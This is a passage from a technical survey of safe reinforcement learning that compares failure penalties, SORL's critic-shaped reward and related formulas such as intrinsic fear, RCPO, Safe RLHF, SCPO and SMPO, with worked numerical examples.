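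Thomas and colleagues outline, but did not test, a lower bound on the penalty C for random environments. They separate actions after which the agent can keep the chance of failure below p from all other actions, which they assume lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. For p = 0.05, q = 0.9 and H = 10, with the same rewards as before and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 1.49. The bound requires qγ^H to be larger than p, so the two groups of actions must differ clearly in risk. In driving, where risk rises smoothly with speed, some action will have a risk right at the cut-off, so q cannot exceed p and no penalty satisfies the inequality.

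Randomness in the policy causes a separate problem. SORL and SMBPO both build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward, scaled by a number called the temperature. The best policy under this objective gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. If an agent has two actions and the unsafe one is worth 5 points less, the agent still takes the unsafe one about 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.6% at a temperature of 2.

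*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proved that no finite penalty removes this risk completely, but a large enough one makes it as small as the designer likes. A higher temperature requires a larger penalty. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each safe state is safe, so an agent that always takes that action after training avoids failure.

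The bonus can also make agents more robust. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum that fails beyond 90 degrees, with a penalty of 90 for failing, and rewarded it for leaning towards an angle it could not hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances after training. A one-legged hopping robot with a failure penalty of 500 also became more robust at higher temperatures, but it hopped more slowly, and some high-temperature training produced a robot that just stood still.

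### Why not choose an enormous penalty

Massiani and colleagues warn that a huge penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble once a neural network has to learn the values, even though larger penalties are always safe in theory. Training usually minimises squared errors, so one error of 446 counts as much as about 200,000 errors of 1. One crash in a training batch can then outweigh everything the network is learning about the task. The network also shares its parameters across states, so the same update may lower its estimates for nearby harmless states.

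They recommend using the smallest penalty that is large enough, and point to classical optimisation methods that adjust the penalty step by step. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the formula for P* requires the time to failure and the worst safe return, which the designer rarely knows. They also leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network only approximates the values.

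Experiments show the same trade-off. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty between 0 and 5 in a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning.

### Estimating the penalty while learning

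ROSARL, short for reward-only safe reinforcement learning, removes the choice from the designer. Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for the Minmax penalty, the smallest one for which the optimal policy makes failure as unlikely as possible, whatever the task rewards. They consider tasks without discounting that end at a goal or at a failure. Their 2023 formula is

Minmax penalty = (r_max − r_min) · D/K

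unless the lowest task reward is already more negative than that. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time any policy takes to finish the task from any state. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and falls towards 0 as the outcome becomes a matter of luck. In the two-step example at the start of this section, the rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives the correct threshold of 2. If K were 0.1, the penalty would be 20.

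*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a later presentation of the work, gives a weaker theory in which D and K only set lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently in general.

The practical algorithm does not use D or K. It records the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. If the estimates have ranged from −3 to 12, the agent receives a reward of −15 the next time it fails. The agent needs no extra network or cost budget, and the rest of the learning algorithm stays the same.

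Because the algorithm keeps the highest and lowest values it has seen, the penalty never shrinks. A larger penalty can also lower the agent's value estimates, which widens the range and raises the penalty again. For example, once the agent has learned that the state just before a crash is worth about −15, the range runs from −15 to 12 and the next penalty is 27. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on this growth in random environments, where each accidental failure can increase the penalty. In the lava grid, the agent learned larger penalties when its moves were more likely to go astray. But if crashes continue, the penalty may grow well past the smallest sufficient value, which brings back the numerical problem.

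Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested ROSARL mainly on a modified task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot drives to goals among obstacles, and any collision ends the episode. They compared ROSARL with the same learning algorithm on its own, a Lagrangian version of that algorithm, and CPO. Over ten runs, the three other methods learned short, risky routes and kept a fairly high failure rate. ROSARL's failure rate was much lower. Its return was also much lower, partly because the task reward favours driving straight at the goal. The two constrained methods had a cost limit of zero. Zhang and colleagues found that this setting often causes trouble for such methods, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that it was the best limit they tried.

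ROSARL handles only failures that end the episode, and treats them all as equally bad. It also produces very cautious agents. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) still use the gap between the lowest and highest value estimates to set the penalty, and stress that this adds no settings to tune.

### The penalty arrives only at the failure

Even a well-chosen penalty is applied only at the unsafe state, and the Bellman updates have to propagate it back to the mistake that led there. The simplest learner keeps a separate value for each state and action and learns from each transition once, as it happens, so each identical crash propagates the penalty back by only one more action. If the car becomes unable to stop 28 steps before it touches the kerb, the penalty doesn't reach the action that caused this until the 29th crash.

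Replaying stored transitions makes this much faster, because the agent can carry the penalty's effect back several steps without crashing again. It still has to learn a chain of values, each of which depends on the next and also includes the task rewards along the way.

An earlier penalty would help. If the designer could mark the irrecoverable states as failures, H* would be zero and the bound on C would be 1 in every row of the table. Massiani and colleagues likewise advise penalising the earlier of two states when one leads inevitably to the other. But the designer usually cannot list the irrecoverable states. Honari and colleagues consider the raw failure signal too sparse to shape the reward directly, so they use the safety critic's estimate instead. The critic also learns backwards from failures, so its first warnings come just as late. Once it has learned to give them, though, it can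 lower the reward of a risky action at the moment the agent takes it.

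## How SORL uses the critic to change the reward

SORL lowers the reward of a risky action by combining the task reward and a danger score into a single number.

### Two objectives in one number

Honari and colleagues score each policy by its expected return on the task and its expected discounted cost, where a failure has a cost of 1. One policy dominates another if its return is at least as high and its cost at least as low. For example, a policy with a return of 80 and a cost of 0.02 dominates one with a return of 70 and a cost of 0.05. If the second policy instead has a return of 100 and a cost of 0.10, neither dominates the other. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and someone has to choose one of them.

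A constrained MDP sets the trade-off between return and safety with a budget on cost. SORL instead combines both objectives into one shaped reward and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on it. Honari and colleagues want a policy with a higher shaped return to always dominate one with a lower shaped return. No reward can guarantee this when the objectives conflict. If one policy has a return of 100 and a safer one has a return of 80, neither dominates, but ranking policies by a single number still puts one above the other. The shaped reward therefore sets a compromise between the objectives. *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Honari, 2024) describes the critic weight λ as the setting that determines where on the Pareto front the agent ends up.

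### The shaped reward

The rule has three cases, where r is the task reward and Q_safe is the critic's score for the action:

- if r is zero or positive, the shaped reward is (1 − λQ_safe) · r
- if r is negative, the shaped reward is λQ_safe · r
- if the agent fails, the shaped reward is −C

The next table applies the first two cases with λ = 2.

| Q_safe | Task reward +2 | Task reward +1 | Task reward −1 |
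|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Negative rewards need a separate rule because multiplying them by (1 − λQ_safe) would raise the reward when the agent is in danger. At a score of 0.6, for example, a reward of −1 would become +0.2. *SCPO* (2023) multiplies every reward by a score that is 1 for a safe action and 0 for one that always violates the constraint, which works as intended only if rewards are never negative.

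Honari also writes the first two cases as one formula:

shaped reward = max(r, 0) − λQ_safe|r|

In this form, the rule replaces any negative reward with zero and then subtracts a risk penalty. The penalty grows with the critic's score and with the size of the task reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the penalty also grows tenfold, so the same λ keeps the same balance between reward and risk, but the weight ν in r − νc would need adjusting.

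Because the penalty is proportional to the reward, a larger reward cannot make a dangerous step worthwhile in itself. Once Q_safe exceeds 1/λ, which is 0.5 in the table, every positive reward becomes negative, and larger rewards become more negative. For example, if a robot is rewarded for speed and Q_safe is 0.6, running fast changes from +2 to −0.4, running slowly changes from +1 to −0.2, and standing still stays at 0, so the modified reward favors slowing down. If λ is 1 or less, a positive reward never becomes negative, because Q_safe cannot exceed 1.

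Slowing down is sometimes the more dangerous choice, and the shaped reward can still favour it. Suppose a car is on a level crossing with a train approaching. Driving on has a task reward of +1 and a score of 0.6, because the policy often stops again a moment later. Stopping has a task reward of 0 and a score of 0.9. With λ = 2, driving on earns −0.2 and stopping earns 0, so the shaped reward for this step favours stopping, even though it is more dangerous. Only the later penalty for the collision can correct this.

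The same gap affects any task whose reward is usually zero. If a robot gets +1 at its goal and 0 everywhere else, the critic's score doesn't change the reward on the way there, however dangerous the route. The agent then learns about danger only from −C and from the goal rewards it misses. SORL's risk-based change to the reward works best when the task gives some reward at almost every step.

### One step of training

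Honari and colleagues build SORL on soft actor-critic, but the method could use any model-free algorithm, because safety enters only through the reward. The agent has a policy, two critics for the shaped reward and two safety critics. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. The policy picks an action, and both safety critics score it. The algorithm keeps the higher score.
2. The agent carries out the action and observes the task reward, the next state and whether it has failed.
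3. The algorithm updates the lowest and highest task rewards seen so far, and recalculates C and λ from them.
4. It computes the shaped reward and stores it with the transition in the main buffer. If the agent has failed, it also stores a copy in a second buffer.
5. It trains the policy and the reward critics on the main buffer, and the safety critics on both buffers.

Taking the higher score makes the agent more pessimistic, which guards against a critic that underestimates danger. Soft actor-critic and Thomas and colleagues' SMBPO also make the agent more pessimistic, but by using the lower estimate from two reward critics, because overestimating reward is the more harmful error there.

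Suppose a walking robot has seen task rewards between −0.5 and 2. Honari and colleagues set the failure horizon H* to 10 in every task, and with γ = 0.99 the bound from the previous section gives

C > (2 + 0.5)/0.99¹⁰ − 2 ≈ 0.76

The algorithm uses a value just above the bound. If the robot later earns a reward of 4, the bound rises to 0.98. Like SMBPO, the algorithm estimates the range from experience, so the designer doesn't need to know it in advance.

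The algorithm then adjusts λ to bring the safety margin Δ, a quantity from SORL's proof, close to a value the designer chose. According to Honari, the equation that links λ to Δ is linear in almost all cases. When it is not, an exact solution is hard to derive, so the algorithm searches for a solution near the starting value of λ. SORL therefore has no risk threshold to tune, but the designer still has to choose Δ for each task.

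Say λ is 2, the safety critics score the robot's next step at 0.15 and 0.25, and the step earns a task reward of 1.2. The algorithm uses the higher score, 0.25, and stores a shaped reward of (1 − 0.5) × 1.2 = 0.6. If the robot falls instead, the algorithm stores about −0.77, regardless of the critics' scores.

A penalty of 0.77 is less than the reward for one good step. The bound on C is for a penalty that repeats at every step. SMBPO therefore gives each unsafe state a value of −C/(1 − γ), which would be −77 here, but SORL's pseudocode stores −C once and ends the episode. If the program adds nothing further, the main deterrent is the reward the robot loses by falling. That loss is up to 100 points of discounted return for a robot that would otherwise earn 1 point at every step, but almost nothing for one that expects little reward from the rest of the episode.

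SORL's definition and pseudocode also differ in when the agent receives −C. In the definition, the agent receives it whenever the next state is not safe, which includes irrecoverable states. The algorithm cannot recognise irrecoverable states, so it applies −C only when it observes a failure. After a mistake puts the agent in an irrecoverable state, the safety critic has to signal the danger until the failure occurs.

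The second buffer, which the paper confusingly calls D_safe, gives the safety critics more failures to learn from. If the reward critics used it too, they would give the penalty too much weight when outcomes involve chance.

Honari's thesis adds a variant, Adaptive SORL, that adjusts λ during training. After updating the policy on the shaped reward, it estimates how a small change in λ would have altered the new policy's return on the original task reward. It then moves λ in the direction that raises this return, but rejects the change if Δ would no longer be positive. Adaptive SORL also stores task rewards and reshapes them with the current critic whenever it trains, whereas SORL keeps the shaped reward it first computed.

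### Discouraged but never forbidden

Suppose a robot can cross a room on a narrow path beside a drop, earning 1 point per step, or on a wide path, earning 0.7. After a few falls, the critic scores steps on the narrow path at 0.3 and steps on the wide path at 0.02. With λ = 2, the reward per step becomes 0.4 on the narrow path and 0.66 on the wide path. The robot begins to favour the wide path, although it made most of its narrow-path crossings without falling.

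SQRL, with its usual cut-off of 0.1, would reject all of those steps on the narrow path. A SORL agent only becomes less likely to take them, and because its policy is partly random, it still crosses the path occasionally. These crossings provide the data to correct the critic if it has overestimated the danger, and the path's reward then recovers. If the critic is right, some crossings end in another fall. The agent may also keep using the path if it leads to a large reward in a safe place, because the risk penalty applies only to the steps on the path.

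How early the warning comes depends on γ_safe. Honari used 0.5 for Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and 0.6 for the other tasks, both far below the 0.99 used for rewards. The next table shows the scores at γ_safe = 0.6 for an agent that is certain to fail, and how much of a +1 task reward remains when λ = 2.

| Steps until failure | Q_safe | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
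| 3 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −C, because this step ends in failure |

Over the nine steps before the last one, the task reward totals 9 and the shaped reward totals 7.2. At γ_safe = 0.9, the shaped reward would total −0.9. For the car braking from 80 km/h, the crash becomes certain 28 steps before it happens, and a discount of 0.6 gives a score of less than one in a million at that point. The critic therefore hardly changes the reward for the mistake that makes the crash certain. The reward critics have to learn that this mistake is bad by propagating the low rewards and the penalty back from the last few steps.

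In return, the critic learns faster. It needs about 5 full rounds of updates to cut its largest error to a tenth, instead of 22 at 0.9. This speed matters in Honari and colleagues' experiments because they disabled pre-training, so the critic has learned nothing about failure at the start.

Until the critic has learned something, its scores distort the reward at random. If it scores every action at 0.5, then with λ = 2 every positive reward becomes 0 and the agent cannot tell good progress from poor progress. Once the score for a harmless action has fallen to 0.1, the reward for the same step rises from 0 to 0.8. An action's reward also changes whenever the policy's later behaviour becomes safer or less safe, because the score depends on that behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such methods can fail in additional ways because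 the learner and its reward change together, and recommends also reporting results with the shaping frozen.

### Costs that vanish where the agent is safe

The first row of the λ = 2 table shows a serious weakness in SORL. When Q_safe is 0, a task reward of −1 becomes 0, so the agent no longer receives a penalty for a step whose total reward would have been negative.

Designers often rely on such costs. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot in a maze that receives −1 at every step, so that it learns to leave as quickly as possible. In another example, a robot arm gets +1 for each object it places and a small negative reward for jerky movement. Under SORL, the penalty for jerky movement would still count on steps when the arm places an object, but would disappear on all other steps as long as the arm is safe.

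Suppose the maze has a pit. The robot can leave in 4 steps by walking past it, and the critic scores two of those steps at 0.05. The robot can also take an 8-step detour or stay in a corner forever, and the critic scores every step of these two plans at 0. The next table gives the return of each plan if the robot carries it out without falling, with λ = 2 and γ = 0.99. In the last two columns, the step that reaches the exit has a reward of +10 instead of −1.

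| Plan | Task return | Shaped return | Task return, exit pays +10 | Shaped return, exit pays +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps past the pit | −3.94 | −0.20 | 6.73 | 9.51 |
| 8-step detour | −7.73 | 0 | 2.53 | 9.32 |
| Stay for ever | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

Without a reward at the exit, the shaped return ranks the best plan last and the detour no higher than staying in the corner. If the maze had no detour, staying forever would have the highest shaped return. Soft actor-critic would worsen the problem, because its bonus for varied actions is never negative when the set of moves is fixed, so the robot could collect more of it by wandering for longer.

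A reward of +10 at the exit restores the correct order. The robot still gains little by hurrying, because the short route's advantage over the detour shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.19. Most of the remaining time pressure comes from discounting, which makes a later +10 worth slightly less.

This would matter in a realistic task from Honari's thesis, in which a robot arm must carry a mug of coffee to a cup and pour it. Until the mug is within 5 centimetres of the target, the reward is minus twice its distance from the target, with optional deductions for acceleration and spilling. Honari trained the arm with a different algorithm. Under SORL's rule, an arm with a danger score of 0 would receive no reward for bringing the mug closer until it was almost there.

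This weakness affects running robots less. In the tasks by Thomas and colleagues, one of which Honari and colleagues adapted for SORL, the reward is forward movement minus a small penalty for large actions. If a robot gains 1.5 for moving forward and loses 0.1 for large actions, its total is 1.4, which is positive, so the penalty still counts. The negative reward disappears only when the robot stands still or moves backwards, which a robot that runs well rarely does. Experiments on such tasks are therefore unlikely to reveal the weakness.

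Honari and colleagues do not explain why their rule removes negative rewards in safe situations, but removing them can make failure easier to prevent. In the satellite example from Massiani and colleagues, negative rewards in safe states raised the penalty needed to make the agent avoid failure. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes a related problem with a simulated pendulum. When every step is penalised and a fall ends the episode, the optimiser can converge on letting the pendulum fall early to avoid further penalties. SORL's test tasks also end at the first failure, and Honari and colleagues removed the constant reward for staying upright that many such tasks include. If the agent receives no negative rewards while it is safe, it has no reason to end the episode early.

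A drawback is that SORL can change which safe policy is best. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes policy invariance, a common requirement that reward shaping leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. A safety method has to break this requirement when the best policy for the task is unsafe. In the maze, however, SORL also removes the difference between a robot that leaves safely and one that never leaves.

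Other formulas avoid this. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a weight that stays close to 1 until the predicted cost nears the budget, so a step cost would survive in safe places. A smaller change to SORL would be to keep the negative reward and still subtract the charge:

shaped reward = r − λQ_safe|r|

With λ = 2, a step reward of −1 would stay at −1 when the score is 0 and fall to −2.2 when the score is 0.6. The robot in the maze would hurry again, but it could also avoid further negative rewards by falling into the pit, so the designer would need a larger failure penalty.

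## Other formulas for putting the critic into the reward

In SORL the risk penalty grows with the size of the task reward, so a step with zero task reward has no penalty, however dangerous it is. Some other algorithms subtract a danger score or a cost from the reward. Others multiply the reward by the chance of staying safe, and one multiplies it by a weight that depends on a cost budget.

### Subtracting a danger score

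*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described an early version, intrinsic fear, which was meant to prevent forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid crashes, its recent experience contains hardly any, and the old ones drop out of the replay buffer. The network's estimates for dangerous states then drift until the agent tries those states again. A large failure penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the buffer along with the crashes.

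They showed this in a simple game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a slope earns more reward the higher it stands but dies if it steps off the top. They trained a deep Q-network, which learns Q with a neural network and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. It soon played well, but with more training it began walking uphill from every position and over the edge.

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model F. When the agent fails, the algorithm labels the last few states before the failure as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. It keeps the two kinds in separate buffers, so the dangerous states are never lost. The fear model is an ordinary classifier trained on these labels, without a Bellman target. The agent then learns from

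shaped reward = r − wF(s′)

where w is a fixed weight. At the failure itself, the agent loses the full w.

The fear radius, the number of states before a failure that count as dangerous, determines how early the warning comes. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius in Cart-Pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. On the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole, so they raised the radius to 20. In general, the radius has to be longer than the failure horizon, or the labels cover only states in which the agent can no longer prevent the failure. The car braking from 80 km/h needed a warning 2.8 seconds before impact, but a radius of 5 steps would give one only half a second before.

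Half of every training batch comes from the danger buffer, so the fear model overestimates risk, as any critic does when failures are overrepresented in its training data. If 1% of all states are dangerous, it estimates a 92% risk for a state that leads to failure 10% of the time. The reward also penalizes the agent repeatedly for the same failure. With a radius of 20, the penalties before an inevitable crash add up to about 20 times w. The right w therefore depends on the radius and on how rare failures are.

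Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the method can lose. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, then training on the shaped reward loses at most wε of average reward per step. With w = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. With w = 40, which they used in Adventure Seeker, the same ε gives a limit of 0.8 out of a possible 1, so the guarantee is very weak. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of failures.

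In Adventure Seeker, agents with the fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In three Atari video games, where every lost life counted as a failure, the agents earned more reward. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent had found a way to trade lives for points.

In *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, Fan and Li (2019) also trained a critic to predict future safety costs. They left the reward unchanged and added the safety estimates to the objective that the policy maximises.

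### Subtracting the cost itself

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) train the agent on r − νc, where c is the observed cost of the step and ν is the Lagrange multiplier described in the first section. A single critic learns the value of this shaped reward, so there is no separate safety critic. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and ν slowest, so the slower parts stay nearly constant while the faster ones adjust. Tessler and colleagues proved that training converges to a policy within the cost limit, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost is within the limit.

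"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" (RCPO) compared its method with fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. No fixed weight suited every robot. At a weight of 0.1, the four-legged Ant earned a reward of 1,012 and stayed well within the limit, but the humanoid exceeded the limit and HalfCheetah earned no reward. RCPO adjusted the weight for each robot and brought HalfCheetah to a reward of 1,547, though with a torque of 26.7%. RCPO ended slightly above the limit on three of the six.

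Zhang and Guo object that methods of this kind penalise only the cost so far and ignore future violations. That is true of the reward for a single step, but RCPO's critic passes later penalties back to earlier actions, as it does with rewards. A separate safety critic does have the advantage that its estimates stay valid when ν changes, whereas RCPO's critic has to relearn its values. The safety critic also predicts future cost, and the algorithm can compare that prediction with a budget or use it to scale the reward.

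Language-model training uses the same structure. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge a model's answers separately for helpfulness and harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, then maximised reward minus ν times cost. The cost model scores a finished answer, whereas a safety critic forecasts failure. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that the cost model reacts to alarming words, and that it rated as unsafe an answer advising someone to call a locksmith. They use a classifier instead, and replace ν with a fixed weight that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. Guaranteeing a smaller excess requires a proportionally larger weight, and *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty weights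 can make training noisier and policies too cautious. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while it generates an answer. Recent papers such as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use the original Safe RLHF reward and cost models.

### Multiplying by the chance of staying safe

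Safety critic policy optimization, the algorithm in *SCPO*, uses a critic for which high means safe. Its score p is the probability that the whole episode stays within a cost budget, and the basic rule is

shaped reward = r · pᵏ

where the designer chooses the exponent k. At k = 1 the rule has a simple meaning. The expected shaped return equals the expected return when rewards count only in episodes that stay within the budget.

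An episode that has gone over budget cannot become safe again, so the right action can depend on how much of the budget the agent has already used. SCPO therefore adds the share of the budget used so far to the state. Without it, the critic would have to give the same score to two robots in otherwise identical states, even if one had used none of its budget and the other was about to exceed it.

*SCPO* illustrates the choice of k with an agent that has two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 200 but breaks the safety limit half the time, and the safe one gives a reward of 20. At first, the agent picks both actions equally often. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of the agent's current choices, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

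| k | Risky action, shaped | Safe action, shaped | Advantage of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 20 | −3.75 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 20 | −9.6 |
| ∞ | 0 | 20 | −10 |

At k = 1, an agent that fails loses only the reward it would have earned, and half of 200 is still far more than 20. A higher exponent makes the agent more cautious, as though it received the reward only if k independent attempts all stayed safe.

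How large k must be depends on the rewards and the risk. In this example, the agent chooses the safe action once k is above 3.3. If the risky action failed only one time in ten, k would have to be at least 22. SCPO's tests used values between 2 and 5. At k = 4, the agent would still value this risky action at 131 and choose it over the safe action, which is worth 20. But a very high k magnifies the critic's errors. If the critic gives a perfectly safe action a score of 0.95, the action keeps 81% of its reward at k = 4 but only 32% at k = 22.

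With infinite k, only actions that are certain to be safe have any value. This fails when no such action exists. In a second example, the cautious action stays safe 70% of the time and the risky one 50%, with the same rewards as before. At k = 4, the risky action is worth more, 12.5 against 4.8. At k = 8, the cautious action is worth more, 1.15 against 0.78. With infinite k, both are worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

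The full rule therefore includes a cost term:

shaped reward = r · pᵏ − β(1 − pᵏ)c

The number β sets the strength of the cost term. This term lets the agent distinguish between two actions that are equally likely to break the budget when one does far more damage. It also helps at the start of training, when SCPO's critic scores nearly everything as unsafe. The task reward almost vanishes, so the agent first learns to reduce cost, and the task reward returns as p rises. Training in SORL has no such fixed order, because its untrained critic can give any score.

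At k = 0, the factor 1 − pᵏ in the formula above is zero, so the cost term disappears and the agent trains on the plain task reward. *SCPO* states instead that the method becomes an ordinary Lagrangian one at k = 0, with β as the multiplier. This holds for a variant in the paper's appendix that subtracts βc in full, but not for the formula above.

### Multiplying the value instead of the reward

In *A Multiplicative Value Function for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bührer, Zhang and colleagues apply the safety critic to the whole expected return instead of to each reward. One critic estimates V, the return the agent would get if violations had no consequences. The other estimates Φ, the probability of a violation. The policy learns from

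combined value = (V − V_min)(1 − Φ) + V_min

where V_min is the lowest value of V in any state. Rearranging the formula makes its meaning clearer:

combined value = (1 − Φ)V + ΦV_min

The agent's expected return is its normal return if it stays safe and V_min, the worst return anywhere, if it does not. V_min therefore acts as a failure penalty and, like the penalty in ROSARL, comes from the agent's own value estimates.

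In SCPO's first example, the result depends entirely on V_min. If V_min is 0, the risky action is worth 100 and the agent prefers it, exactly as at k = 1. If V_min is −200, the risky action is worth 0 and the agent prefers the safe action, which is worth 20. The preference changes at −160. In a task where V_min is not very low, an agent would thus accept large risks even if the violations were serious.

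The method's main advantage is that each critic has a simpler function to learn. Just before an obstacle, the value of a state drops sharply from high to very low, which is hard for a single network to learn. With two critics, the reward critic doesn't need to represent this drop, and the safety critic only needs to learn where it occurs. The reward critic also trains on unaltered task rewards, so stored rewards stay valid when the danger estimate changes, unlike in SORL.

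Bührer and colleagues built the method into two standard algorithms, including soft actor-critic, which SORL also uses. They also trained a wheeled robot in simulation and had it drive through a cluttered real room without further training. They leave a theoretical justification to future work.

### Weighting by a cost budget

Safety modulated policy optimization (SMPO), the algorithm by Zhang and Guo, allows some violations and penalises the agent only when it is likely to exceed its budget. At each step, it adds the cost so far in the episode to the critic's estimate of future cost. Ideally, the agent would keep its full reward while this total is within the budget d and receive a huge penalty once it is above. A sudden jump gives the policy no gradient to follow, so SMPO multiplies the reward by a smooth weight:

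weight = [bᵈ/(bᵈ − 1)] · (1 − b^(total − d))

The base b sets how sharply the weight falls. Zhang and Guo use b = 3 and a budget of 25.

| Estimated total cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.996 |
| 23 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 |
| 28 | −26 |

A robot with a budget of 25 and an expected cost of 20 keeps almost all its reward, whereas SORL would reduce the reward for every violation. Like other cost budgets, this formula suits wear better than crashes. With a budget of 1, the weight has already fallen to 0.63 at an expected cost of 0.5, and with a budget of 0 the formula divides by zero.

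The estimated total can also be far too low early in an episode, because it counts past cost in full but discounts future cost. Suppose a robot incurs an average cost of 0.03 per step, or 30 over an episode of 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the correct discounted estimate of its future cost is only 3, so the estimated total doesn't reach 25 until about step 730. For most of that time, the weight stays close to 1.

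Zhang and Guo's critic would predict even less. To prevent overestimates, they add 0.1 times the square of the critic's output to its training loss. If training minimises this loss exactly for a given target, the critic learns the target divided by 1.1. Over many Bellman updates, this has nearly the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9, and the robot's predicted future cost falls from 3 to 0.27. The weight would then depend mostly on cost the robot has already incurred, which Zhang and Guo criticise in earlier methods.

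#### The gradient through the critic

Most methods that alter the reward treat the result as a fixed number when they update the policy. In SMPO, the weight on the current reward depends on predicted cost, which in turn depends on what the policy will do next. Zhang and Guo therefore add a second term to the policy's gradient:

reward × slope of the weight × change in predicted cost as the policy changes

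At a total of 25, the slope is about −1.1. If the reward is 1, lowering the predicted cost by 0.1 raises the shaped reward by about 0.11. The extra term makes costly actions in the next state less likely before the agent has received the lower rewards they bring. The term covers only the policy's next action and ignores later ones, which keeps the calculation short. It has little effect when the total is far below the budget, since the slope at a total of 20 is only −0.005. Zhang and Guo removed the term on two tasks, and reward rose much more slowly without it.

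#### A looser budget at the start

SMPO starts with a budget of 50 and lowers it evenly to 25 over the first 50 training rounds (1.5 million of the 10 million steps), so that an untrained critic doesn't wipe out the reward. In the first round, a robot with an estimated total of 40 still keeps its full reward.

Zhang and Guo found that without this period the agent sometimes failed to learn a good policy. However, the period leads to more violations during training. With 30 episodes per round, an agent that uses the whole allowance incurs about 19,000 more units of cost than a fixed budget would permit.

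### What happens to negative rewards

SORL removes negative rewards where the agent is safe. The other formulas treat negative rewards differently, and some encourage the agent to take risks. The next table shows the shaped reward for task rewards of +1 and −1. "In danger" means a danger score of 0.5 or, for SMPO, an estimated total cost of 26 against a budget of 25. The SCPO rows leave out the cost term.

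| Method | +1, safe | +1, in danger | −1, safe | −1, in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear (w = 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | −1 | −1.25 |
| SORL (λ = 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| SCPO (k = 4), no constant | 1 | 0.06 | −1 | −0.06 |
| SCPO (k = 4), constant of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| SMPO (b = 3) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

Subtraction works for both positive and negative rewards, because danger always lowers the result. The multiplicative value function also works for both. If the expected return is −50 and the worst return, V_min, is −100, a 50% risk lowers the combined value to −75. Without V_min in the formula, the same risk would raise it to −25.

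Because plain SCPO fails, as noted in the previous section, the algorithm adds a constant to every reward, large enough to make them all nonnegative. The agent then receives reward for every step it survives.

In the maze from the previous section, adding a constant of 1.5 turns the step reward of −1 into +0.5. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stays in a safe corner forever collects a return of 50. A robot that leaves in four steps collects about 2, or about 13 if the exit has a reward of +10. With that exit reward, leaving ranked first under SORL, but here staying still has a far higher return.

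If every episode has the same length, the constant does not reward delay. A constant of 1.5 adds a safety bonus of 1.5 · pᵏ at each step. In SCPO's tests, the constant ranged from 0 to 1.5 depending on the task, so it also changed how much safety counted relative to the task. The one task with episodes of varying length had no negative rewards and used a constant of 0.

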